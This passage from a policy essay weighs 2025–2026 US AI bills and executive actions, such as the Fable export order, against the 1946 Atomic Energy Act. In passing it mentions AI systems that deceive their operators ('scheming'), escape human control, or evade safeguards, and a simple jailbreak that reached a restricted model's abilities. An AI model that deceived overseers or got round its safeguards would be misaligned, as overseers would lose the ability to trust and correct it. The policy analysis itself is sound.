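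A company that broke these rules would owe a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. The minimum comes to $365 million a year, or about 0.04 percent of Anthropic's recent $965 billion valuation. A company of that size could treat the minimum as a business expense, so the fine would deter it only if a court set it much higher.

Under the ban on deployment, developers would have to take part in the tests but not pass them, so the ban would be weaker than a licence. A company could receive an official report that its model deceives the people operating it and still release the model the next day. The AEC, by contrast, could refuse plutonium to a laboratory it didn't trust.

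Officials could still use delays in testing as something like a veto. The bill sets no deadline for finishing a test, and the Secretary decides which materials he needs. He could keep asking for more data, and the company would risk the daily fine if it released the model with a request outstanding. Under the 1954 Act, an applicant facing a hostile regulator could at least demand a hearing.

The department could obtain a copy of the weights without buying them, and the company would keep its ownership and its customers. A developer might call this a taking of its trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets are property, but it let the government require pesticide makers to submit test data as a condition of selling their products, provided the makers knew the terms in advance. A court might well apply the same reasoning to weights, at least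 if the department used them only for testing.

The bill also would not create anything like restricted data, so the university group with the cheaper training method could still post its paper. The testing would be classified, but the government can already keep its own results secret. The company would get a report, though customers and outside researchers might never learn that a model had done badly.

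The testers would look for signs of "adverse AI incidents", which the bill defines very broadly. They include weaponization by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", meaning that a system deceives its operators. They also include loss of control, which can mean that a system behaves "contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that replied in English when asked for French would arguably qualify. The definition also covers a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets, which no laboratory test could detect. This breadth matters little while the tests have no pass mark, but it would matter a great deal if Congress later tied a licence to the same definitions.

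### The clause on nationalization

The last of the programme's eight tasks is to draw up ways for the government to prevent or manage artificial superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise". The bill says these could include regulation, "potential nationalization" and other strategic steps. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work on its own for long periods towards broad goals, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control.

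The bill doesn't specify who would decide that superintelligence had become likely, when the options would be due, or who would receive them. It is much more specific about a second document, a plan for permanent federal oversight that the Secretary would have to send Congress within 360 days and update every year. That plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, outline ways to monitor AI chips and cloud computing automatically, and suggest any new office or agency that permanent oversight might need. It doesn't have to cover nationalization, though the Secretary could include that among his options for "scenarios of imminent concern". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

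The bill would attach a condition to the release of models and order a study of licensing, but it would order a study of government ownership only if officials thought superintelligence was coming. If the department used that study to work out which assets the government would need, what they would cost and who would run them, a later Congress could turn the work into a statute within weeks. But the department would have an interest in the outcome, because it runs most of the laboratories that might receive the models.

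Researchers who want to stop the development of superintelligence welcomed the bill. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the bill "a big step in the right direction". It praises the rule that a company must disclose nearly everything about a model before releasing it, and takes the mention of nationalization as a sign that the senators are serious about superintelligence. It doesn't argue that the government should own AI companies. It supports the bill mainly as a foundation, because the tests would build expertise inside the government and set a precedent for placing burdens on AI development.

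Opponents of the bill also have most reason to fear that precedent. An AI company that accepted the tests as harmless might find a year later that it had helped the department argue for licensing such companies.

MIRI's analysis identifies two gaps. The first is that the permanent plan need not cover other countries, although superintelligence built in any country would endanger all of them. The second is that companies would not have to disclose anything before they begin training a model or use it internally. The bill may be somewhat stronger on this second point than MIRI suggests, because its definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start a large training run, and the duty to answer the Secretary's requests doesn't depend on a release. The Secretary could arguably ask about a model still in training, but he would have to know it existed, and no company would have to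 tell him. The breach of Hugging Face eight months later, which began with an unreleased model, was the sort of event that this gap leaves uncovered.

### Blackburn's draft

In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The draft is nearly 300 pages long and covers children's safety, copyright, liability and permits for data centres. Two of its sections would create an Energy Department programme that seems to be taken from Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938. The programme has the same name and the same 90-day deadline, and developers would again have to provide code, training data and weights on request before they could deploy a model. The draft also directs the department to study nationalization.

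The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) calls the draft a threat to American leadership in AI and lists the nationalization study among the draft's worst features, but says little about ownership. Most of its argument on this part of the draft is about the testing programme, so it also applies to S. 2938.

The foundation objects first that the programme would duplicate the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models by agreement with their developers. Blackburn's draft would give CAISI a permanent basis in law, which the foundation supports, but would also create a second testing body at another department without funding for it. S. 2938 contains no funding either.

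The foundation also thinks the government correctly settled the choice between voluntary and compulsory testing when it created CAISI. This is less convincing, because an executive decision about one office doesn't bind Congress, and the incidents of the following summer gave legislators new reasons to reconsider the choice.

Its best argument is the risk of theft. Model weights that cost billions of dollars to produce can fit on a thumb drive, and the Energy Department has a poor record of keeping intruders out. The foundation counts 159 successful intrusions between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into the department's business networks in the SolarWinds breach of 2020. In July 2025, foreign hackers broke into the Kansas City plant that makes roughly 80 percent of the non-nuclear components in American nuclear weapons.

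Poneman was Deputy Secretary during most of the period of those 159 intrusions, yet he regards the department's experience of guarding nuclear secrets as a reason for AI companies to work with it. He and the foundation may be thinking of different networks, since the foundation doesn't claim that any of the intruders reached restricted data. S. 2938 also provides for classified testing, which would presumably use better protected machines. Still, giving the department a copy of a model would create another place from which it could be stolen. A government that owned the models couldn't avoid this risk, but the department could by testing each model on the company's own computers. S. 2938 allows this, since the Secretary receives only what he asks for.

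Despite its title, the draft also conflicts with President Trump's policy. The framework the White House published on March 20 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

### Names that mislead

In July 2026 Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced the ATOMIC Act (AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment). The name refers to the danger that worries the sponsors, not to the way Congress governed atomic energy.

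The ATOMIC Act would have the Energy Department's national laboratories test whether advanced models reveal sensitive nuclear information, get around their safeguards or deceive their operators, according to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The programme would apply to developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, reports that it would also apply to any company that trained a model with an enormous amount of computing power. The department would report to Congress within a year, then annually for the rest of the seven-year programme.

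This bill would not establish government ownership or licensing. Jacobs called its provisions "common-sense guardrails", but Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told Deseret News that the bill is "not putting guardrails on it" and that guardrails are a discussion for later. Caprio's description better fits the sponsors' summary, which lists tests, technical standards and reports but no power to stop a release.

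The bill's one real connection with the 1946 Act is that its definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes a model generating restricted data, the possibility that Zhang and Henderson raise. Testers at the national laboratories can hold the necessary clearances, so the bill would provide part of the formal testing process that Zhang and Henderson want, though only for the largest companies.

Caprio argued that testing the largest models would in effect test smaller ones too, since many small developers train their models on large models' answers. He gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. But a model trained on another's answers doesn't necessarily refuse the same requests, and a small developer may publish the weights, which makes safeguards easy to remove. The laboratories could therefore clear a large company's model and learn very little about the smaller models trained on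 its answers.

Jacobs and Maloy have since begun a broader bill, and on November 19 they and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, published an outline of it. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, and would let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. The three call it the SAFE AI Act but have not yet published its text. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had used the same name in July for a different proposal on testing standards, in a package that also contains a Secure AI Act.

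### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper in circulation by November 17, takes more from nuclear regulation than the ATOMIC Act does, but it is not a bill. It proposes treating AI as the United States treats nuclear materials, dangerous germs and weapons, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous systems.

Its starting point is that nuclear facilities have hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards, while AI companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous. Federal agencies would therefore draw up a common scale for AI, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health officials. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would check it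 against real incidents and publish it within six months.

The nuclear categories are easier to apply than an AI scale would be. The Energy Department sorts its facilities largely by how much of each radioactive isotope they hold, which an inspector can weigh. For AI, officials would have to measure what a model can do, and the result may depend on how hard the testers try and which tools they give the model. Six months is also short, because the White House reviews and public comment alone could take longer if the levels were to bind companies.

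Federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, as they already do in large banks and nuclear power plants. They would have full access to buildings and models and would check the safeguards during development. Their authority would cover national security but not content moderation or business decisions.

The paper doesn't say whether an examiner could block a release. If a power plant's owner ignores an NRC inspector's warning, the commission can suspend the plant's licence. A bank examiner can likewise rely on the regulator's power over the bank. The paper proposes no licence for AI companies, so examiners who found a weak safeguard might be able to do little more than report it.

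The paper proposes penalties only for AI in high-risk military and intelligence work. It says that the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 to bring commercial AI into such work quickly, and that legal protections meant for makers of traditional weapons can shield AI companies when their models fail. The proposal would require independent testing of military AI before use and require contractors to disclose known risks. A contractor that knowingly hid a serious risk could be liable for the resulting harm.

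Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, had proposed government examiners in August. Under the blueprint from ARI (2026), the government would first set binding safety standards for each developer, for the examiners to enforce. Private verifiers could help later, once there was a market for their services that could resist capture by the companies they check. Both documents propose oversight that resembles the NRC's, but without licensing.

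### What the other bills would require

Warner's Secure AI Act, S. 5061, would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the agency could neither refuse approval nor order changes. The company could release the model after 21 days even if the tests were unfinished. The fine for withholding access would start at $100,000 a day, a tenth of the minimum in S. 2938. Warner defines a frontier model by what it can do, so a dangerous model would still be covered if developers found a cheaper way to train it. However, developers would find it harder to know in advance whether the law applied to them.

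The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10 by Representatives Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ) and Mike Lawler (R-NY), is closer to approval regulation. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take another 30. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. That default addresses the problem of delay, which S. 2938 leaves unresolved, but an understaffed agency might let models through without reviewing them.

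Most of the legislative work in the House has gone into a different approach, based on disclosure and private audits. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. Obernolte said they wanted comments before formally introducing it (Roll Call, 2026). Under the draft, private auditors licensed by CAISI would inspect frontier developers. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime".

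The two representatives turned the core of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), developers would have to report critical safety incidents, and large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. The largest developers would have to keep a licensed auditor permanently, but no developer would need a licence itself.

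*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House, 2026) measures a company's size partly by its spending on developing, training, securing and evaluating AI, however its accountants record that spending. A laboratory with a powerful model and few customers would therefore find it harder to avoid coverage under the Act than under Senator Sanders's fund, where the test is revenue alone.

The FRONTIER Act's strongest power is for emergencies. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), another law firm's survey, notes that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if he found an "imminent catastrophic risk". The 1946 Act made using atomic energy illegal until the commission allowed it, whereas developing AI would stay legal under the FRONTIER Act until the Secretary intervened, and he would need evidence of an imminent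 catastrophe to do so. His order could, however, cover a model that had never been released outside the company, which S. 2938's ban on deployment could not.

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power to order a shutdown, but it applies only to systems that companies offer to others. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted the bill, based on Broadband Breakfast's reporting.

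The closest thing in Congress to the licensing monopoly of 1946 is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar. It would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency was ready to review it, but even this bill would leave the models in private hands. Al Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the threshold for the pause is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in S. 2938, and that the maximum prison term is 20 years, four times the 1946 Act's usual maximum for possessing fissionable material without permission.

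Representative Jayapal's charter plan, which she has not yet introduced as a bill, would give Congress a larger part in licensing than the 1946 Act did with its ninety-day wait. Broadband Breakfast reports that every AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and reapproval every ten years. Congress can take years to pass one AI law, and under this plan it would have to vote on each company separately. Each vote would attract lobbyists for the company and its competitors.

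### What could pass

This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills not enacted by then lapse. Senators left for the election without advancing a comprehensive AI package. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee when its sponsors introduced it, and both the Senate and House versions of the Sanders–Casar bill are also in committee. Lieu hopes to pass his kill-switch proposal before the session closes. The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, but Trahan is rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws and add audits of AI that helps build new models. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

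The new Congress will be friendlier to AI regulation, though the president may not be. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, and he names Hawley and Blackburn among the Republicans who have led on the issue. If every Democrat voted in favour, the bill would need four Republican votes to reach 60, and overriding a veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Wiblin suspects that a bill that could win over that many Republicans would be too weak to be much use.

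Hawley and Blumenthal could reintroduce their bill in January, but it would probably return to the Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who chaired the committee until 2025 and may do so again, published her own plan in October. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, she wants NIST to write the safety standards and independent auditors to check that developers meet them before release. The Energy Department's study of nationalization might then need to be included in a larger bill that Congress has to pass.

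## Could the government get the same control without a new law?

Congress may never pass a law like the 1946 Act, but the government already has considerable power over AI companies. It buys their products, controls their exports and issues visas to many of their engineers. If officials want a dangerous model off the market, they can ask its developer to withdraw it, and the developer has plenty of reasons to agree. Some forecasters therefore expect the government to gain control of frontier AI step by step, without creating an AI commission or buying a laboratory. The Trump administration's dealings with AI companies in 2026 are the first real test of that prediction.

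### Soft nationalization

In 2024, Convergence Analysis, an AI research group, predicted that national security worries would push the government to take increasing control of AI laboratories while leaving them privately owned, a process it called soft nationalization. It lists thirteen sets of policy levers, each ranging from mild to severe. Oversight might begin with access to a company's internal data and end with officials stationed permanently inside the laboratory, like the NRC's resident inspectors. A company might first have to name its largest customers, and later sell only through a government agency. The government might also take a golden share, which carries a veto over major decisions. It acquired one in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the firm.

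The researchers expect the government to combine several measures, depending on the threat. In one of their scenarios, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of leading AI researchers with enormous salaries. Washington responds by limiting where such people may work and travel, placing liaison officers in the laboratories and paying for joint research. In another, China pulls ahead in autonomous weapons, and the government demands security clearances, seats on company boards and permits for the best chips. It buys a company outright only in the third scenario, set in 2035, in which a biotechnology start-up's AI makes it easy to design viruses that target particular ethnic groups. It controls the rest of the field with licences and a research ban.

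They consider full nationalization a last resort because it would cost far more than the other levers and might add little. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI laboratories were so tied up with their other businesses that the government could hardly take one without damaging the other. Nationalization would also end the competition that many American policymakers credit for the country's lead. The researchers offer all this as a forecast and say they don't recommend any of the levers.

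Convergence's researchers were partly answering Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, predicted that AI would approach superintelligence within a few years and that the government would have its own project to build it by 2027 or 2028. The Convergence researchers read this as a new Manhattan Project that would absorb all the frontier laboratories, which they thought unrealistic. The two forecasts are closer than that suggests, because Aschenbrenner allowed that the companies might join more or less voluntarily and that the result might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Lockheed Martin, a private company. The main disagreement is over whether the government would merge the laboratories or press each one separately. So far it has pressed them separately, though Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed.

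Soft nationalization is a weaker argument against a new statute than it first appears, because Congress would have to provide many of the levers, including training licences and research secrecy. Convergence's researchers planned to study the legal basis of each lever later. Sceptics of an atomic-style law need to show that the levers a president already has would give the government enough control.

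### The Defense Production Act

The obvious candidate is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which President Biden relied on for the reporting rules in his 2023 order on AI. Mark and Scher reviewed the law section by section and concluded that it could not support either a secrecy rule or a system for approving models. Congress wrote the DPA to get the military more of what it needs, whereas a safety rule would hold a product back.

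The president can put government orders ahead of private contracts and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Mark and Scher think a generous reading of these powers would let him make cloud companies serve government-vetted customers first, or turn away unvetted ones. That would make computing power harder to get, but a developer with its own data centre could still release whatever it liked.

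The DPA also makes it a crime to hoard a material that the president has designated as scarce. Advanced chips might qualify, but model weights would not, since anyone who has them can make another copy for almost nothing. A third section lets the government compel companies to hand over information, which could include notice of a large training run, but it gives the government no power to stop the run or to keep the developer from publishing the weights. The president also has general authority to carry out the DPA, but only for the purposes Congress gave the law. None of these sections would make a training method secret.

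If the president stretched the law anyway, he would have to assign enforcement to an agency, and would probably run into the major questions doctrine. Biden's order avoided this problem because nobody challenged it before President Trump revoked it. Mark and Scher don't completely rule out using the DPA, but they consider the risk of losing in court too high to base a policy on the act. They also note that emergency-powers legislation might let a president restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency. But approval before release is meant to prevent such an emergency, so it would have to start well before one.

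In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic for nearly the opposite purpose. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, and officials wanted those limits removed. This was closer to what Congress had in mind in 1950, because the military was demanding that a company supply it with something. Anthropic could have replied that it didn't make the product the Pentagon was ordering, a model without its usual restrictions.

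Instead of carrying out the threat, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved in March to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise military systems. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, calls that attempt legally dubious. Anthropic sued, and the case was still going at the end of June, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

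The dispute is a reason to doubt that the DPA could stand in for an AI safety law. The government would most naturally use the DPA to make a frontier developer provide more, and in this case that meant a model with fewer safeguards.

### The letter about Fable

Export controls proved much more powerful. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model. Fable routed some questions, including those on cybersecurity and biology, to an older, less capable model. The Miami Herald published a claim by a person close to the company that the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release.

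Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get permission before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic noted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the ban covered its own foreign employees and that, to be sure of complying, it would have to switch off both models for every customer, which it had done by midnight.

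Anthropic also complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. CNN later learned that Amazon had told the government about a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards to reach the abilities of Mythos (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic called the jailbreaks simple and said that other public models had similar weaknesses.

Commerce cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports for military intelligence. The department could act within a day because the export rules let it impose an immediate licence requirement on a single company by sending an "is informed" letter, without publishing a proposed rule or waiting for comments.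 Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the legal publication Just Security.

The second ground was a poor fit. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, that regulation concerns military-intelligence users from a fixed set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Commerce applied it to the whole world, so a Canadian accountant would have needed a licence to use Fable. Commerce also did not explain what military-intelligence purpose the models served. The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have qualified for an exception for software that is already widely available. That defence is uncertain because customers used the model over the internet and never received a copy. But for the same reason, the government would have had to explain what the company was exporting to them.

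Commerce let Anthropic provide Mythos to selected organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after eighteen days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had promised to deal with the models' security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. The controls ended without a court ruling, so the legal question remains open. Tech Policy Press describes the government's authority over AI models as unsettled.

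The R Street Institute objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as numbered parts that an inspector can find. In Anthropic's case, the company's own servers were the chokepoint, and the controls took effect in less than seven hours. The objection is much stronger for a model whose weights are public, because a letter to the developer could not recall them.

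OpenAI was about to release a new model, GPT-5.6, while Anthropic's models were switched off. The White House asked OpenAI to limit the release. It did not issue an export order, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight. On June 26 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said only partners approved by the administration would get the first version. The company called this a short-term step towards broader availability and said such a process should not become "the long-term default".

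ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls the treatment of the two companies "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". The description is partly fair, because for a few days these two leading developers could offer their newest models only to customers the government accepted. But a licensing scheme has conditions that an applicant can read and try to meet, while Anthropic had to learn what officials wanted by talking to them.

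The events of June fit the forecast of soft nationalization fairly well. Within about two weeks, the government had taken control of who could use the best models, without buying anything and without a vote in Congress. But Convergence's researchers had expected Washington to avoid holding back American AI unless China accepted similar limits, and it unilaterally pulled the most capable American model from the market, though it left Anthropic free to train the next one.

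### A pledge and a task force

By the autumn the administration was relying on companies' promises. On September 29 President Trump and executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, the accord calls for risk assessments, outside reviews and internal checks on what the companies' models can do. Signing was voluntary and the agreement seems to have no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

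The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might still be able to act against a company that broke the accord. It can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise may count as deception. But the promise to customers would have to be fairly definite, and a general commitment to assess risks may be too vague.

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to him and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the FTC's chairman, a defence undersecretary and the head of the federal personnel office. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) says the group will look for ways to improve the response to AI incidents using authority the government already has.

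The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which puts the deadline at February 12, 2027. The Force's leaders commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers and did not discuss new laws or rules. One of the leaders, Emil Michael, is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches and jailbreaks.

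The leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility, but they didn't say what they would do about it. In most years a company could ignore such a warning from a group with no powers of its own. After June, an AI company has to consider that the next letter from Commerce might concern its own model. The levers reinforce one another in practice because a request carries more weight when the same government has recently shown what it can do to a company that displeases it.

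The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will coordinate investigations, recommend enforcement priorities and write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI. But prosecutors can apply only existing laws, and no federal statute makes it a crime to release a model on the grounds that it is dangerous. The department's memorandum also asks for advice on legislation that would promote AI "without burdensome regulation", so the task force is unlikely to propose a licensing bill.

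The executive actions of 2026 gave the government a temporary version of one of the three powers in the 1946 Act. For about two weeks, officials decided who could use certain models, but they did not take ownership of them. They came closest to the Act's secrecy rules when they barred Anthropic's foreign employees from Fable and Mythos. That ban resembles the background checks of 1946, except that the AEC examined each person's history, while Commerce excluded people by nationality alone.

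### The case for writing it down

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, thinks the Fable order shows why Congress should legislate. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), he accepts that the order may have been wise, depending on how serious the jailbreak was. But he objects that the government seemed to be taken by surprise and used powers that were not designed for AI, with "no due process for the affected company". If Congress does nothing, he expects national security officials to keep deciding each case at their own discretion, without the staff or structure that a statute could give them.

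Due process generally requires the government to tell people why it is acting against them and give them a fair chance to answer. Anthropic got a letter without specifics and had to comply the same evening. The government can sometimes act first and hear objections afterwards, as when it seizes contaminated food, and a dangerous jailbreak might justify the same treatment. But the government would still have to give the company a prompt hearing, and the export-control law makes one hard to get. Congress exempted decisions under that law from the usual requirements for public comment and from the ordinary procedure for challenging an agency in court. Anthropic could have argued that the order was unconstitutional, but it would have had a harder time arguing that Commerce had got its facts wrong.

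The administration's best defence is that it could act quickly. A commission that needed nine months to change a rule would have been useless on June 12, if the jailbreak was as serious as officials believed. Bullock argues that the government should build up expertise before it needs it, because an agency can't acquire it in days or even months. An agency that already knew the models and had a settled way of testing jailbreaks might have responded just as quickly, and perhaps more narrowly. It could have ordered Anthropic to repair Fable's safeguards within a week while leaving the model available to hospitals and banks.

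A new law would not automatically end the letters, though few of the people calling for legislation seem to have noticed this. Bullock wrote in support of a revised Great American AI Act, but Anthropic could have followed all of that draft's disclosure and audit rules and still received the letter. Even with the FRONTIER Act's emergency power in force, a Commerce Secretary who couldn't show an imminent catastrophic risk could use export controls instead, which have a looser standard, unless Congress made the new procedure the only one.

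If Congress did close off the older route, companies would at least know in advance which models the law covered. Commerce restricted two models by name. If Anthropic was right that its competitors' models had similar weaknesses, a rule based on what a model can do would have applied to them as well. An executive order of September 29 calls for a proposed federal definition of "Super Intelligence", according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. But a later president could drop a definition adopted by executive order.

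A published threshold would also make favouritism easier to detect. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon when the Fable letter arrived. Nothing in the public record proves that the dispute influenced Commerce, and the department lifted the controls within three weeks. But without a standard that applied to everyone, outsiders could not check whether the dispute had played a part. ARI wants the government to be able to restrict or pause a dangerous model, but only through "a fair and clearly defined procedure", and with penalties that do not depend on "political whims".

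A law modelled closely on the 1946 Act would provide much less of this protection than its admirers might expect. The original commission could revoke licences at any time, so an AI company under a similar commission would be almost as exposed as Anthropic was in June. Anyone who wants a statute because the Fable letter was unfair should therefore prefer the 1954 Act as a model, because it gave a right to a hearing, and should also want an appeal to a court that can examine the evidence, in secret if necessary.

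The 1946 Act provided much better oversight because the AEC had to keep a joint congressional committee informed of its work without being asked. The Super Intelligence Force has no comparable duty to Congress. Members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee got their explanation of the Fable order at a budget hearing in July, after the controls had been lifted. Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told them that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to investigate the AI companies. Those majorities could also call Lutnick and Clayton, but they will have to know what to ask.

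## Does the history of atomic energy support copying it?

An Atomic Energy Act for AI is a good idea only if AI today is enough like atomic energy in 1946, and if the original law worked. Critics dispute both points and are mostly right about the first, although several of the differences they list are smaller than they look. The Atomic Energy Commission's record is harder to judge, because much of what people praise or blame it for happened after Congress replaced the 1946 Act.

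### Public money and private money

In 1946 the government was reorganising a programme it had paid for, whereas private companies built frontier AI. In 2024 Convergence's researchers put the AI industry's private funding at more than $1 trillion and said the industry had tens of thousands of participants. The funding figure is imprecise, and roughly ten times what Mark and Scher report for private AI investment that year. But even a tenth of it would match a year of spending on the Manhattan Project, which according to Lawfare cost about 0.4 percent of national output annually, equivalent to $100 billion today.

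Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count 51 notable machine-learning models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. They conclude that AI is too widely spread for officials to lock down. Poneman makes a similar point when he writes that the analogy with fission "breaks down rather quickly", since he thinks governments have already missed their chance at a monopoly. But he was answering calls for a Manhattan Project for AI, not for a copy of the 1946 Act, and his objection counts against public ownership much more than against licences or secrecy.

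The count of 51 models also overstates the difficulty. A law on frontier AI would cover only a handful of developers, far fewer than the thousands of banks that federal examiners already supervise. Private ownership mainly makes a takeover more expensive and disruptive. When the Army transferred the plants to a civilian commission in January 1947, hardly anyone lost a business. An AI commission, by contrast, would have to pay shareholders and separate the models from the companies' other products.

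### Copying weights and counting chips

In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Steven Koonin, a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, contrasts plutonium, which can't be downloaded, with a model's weights file, which anyone with access can copy in seconds and run without any outward sign. Satellite images can reveal enrichment plants, and seismographs can detect bomb tests. Koonin thinks AI is harder to detect than even biological weapons, because companies that make DNA to order can watch for dangerous sequences. Klyman and Piliero add that anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply remove its safeguards with some further training.

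Supporters of the comparison point to chips. Klyman and Piliero concede that a frontier model, like a bomb, needs a limited physical input, and that the United States and China hold more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. The data centres for the largest training runs are also hard to hide. Koonin's example of an undetectable project is a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on rented cloud servers. That is far smaller than today's leading models, and a law on frontier AI would probably not cover it.

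However, chips limit training a model much more than running it. Someone who stole the plans for a bomb in 1946 still needed plutonium, but anyone with enough hardware can run a stolen model's weights. The 1946 Act's rules on owning plutonium would do little to protect a file of weights, but its background checks, security rules and inspections of contractors might help. A commission could impose all of these on private companies as conditions of a licence.

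### Civilian uses

A nuclear power plant can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from the used fuel. Klyman and Piliero say US nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries rely on this distinction. AI has no equivalent, since a system that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation*, Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian at the University of Vienna who has written a history of the International Atomic Energy Agency, doubts that the line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology was ever that clear. She points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where the line lay. Governments drew it through years of negotiation. Negotiators could draw lines for AI too, but nuclear negotiators could argue over quantities,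 such as how far a country had enriched its uranium, and nobody has yet found a similarly convenient number to measure what an AI model can do.

In 1946 people also expected atomic energy to have uses almost everywhere. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) quotes a Newsweek report from the period that anticipated atomic cars and aeroplanes, small power plants for individual homes, and tiny generators wired into clothing to keep the wearer cool in summer. Congress knew about these hopes when it created the monopoly. It could disappoint them with little harm because nobody had any of these products yet.

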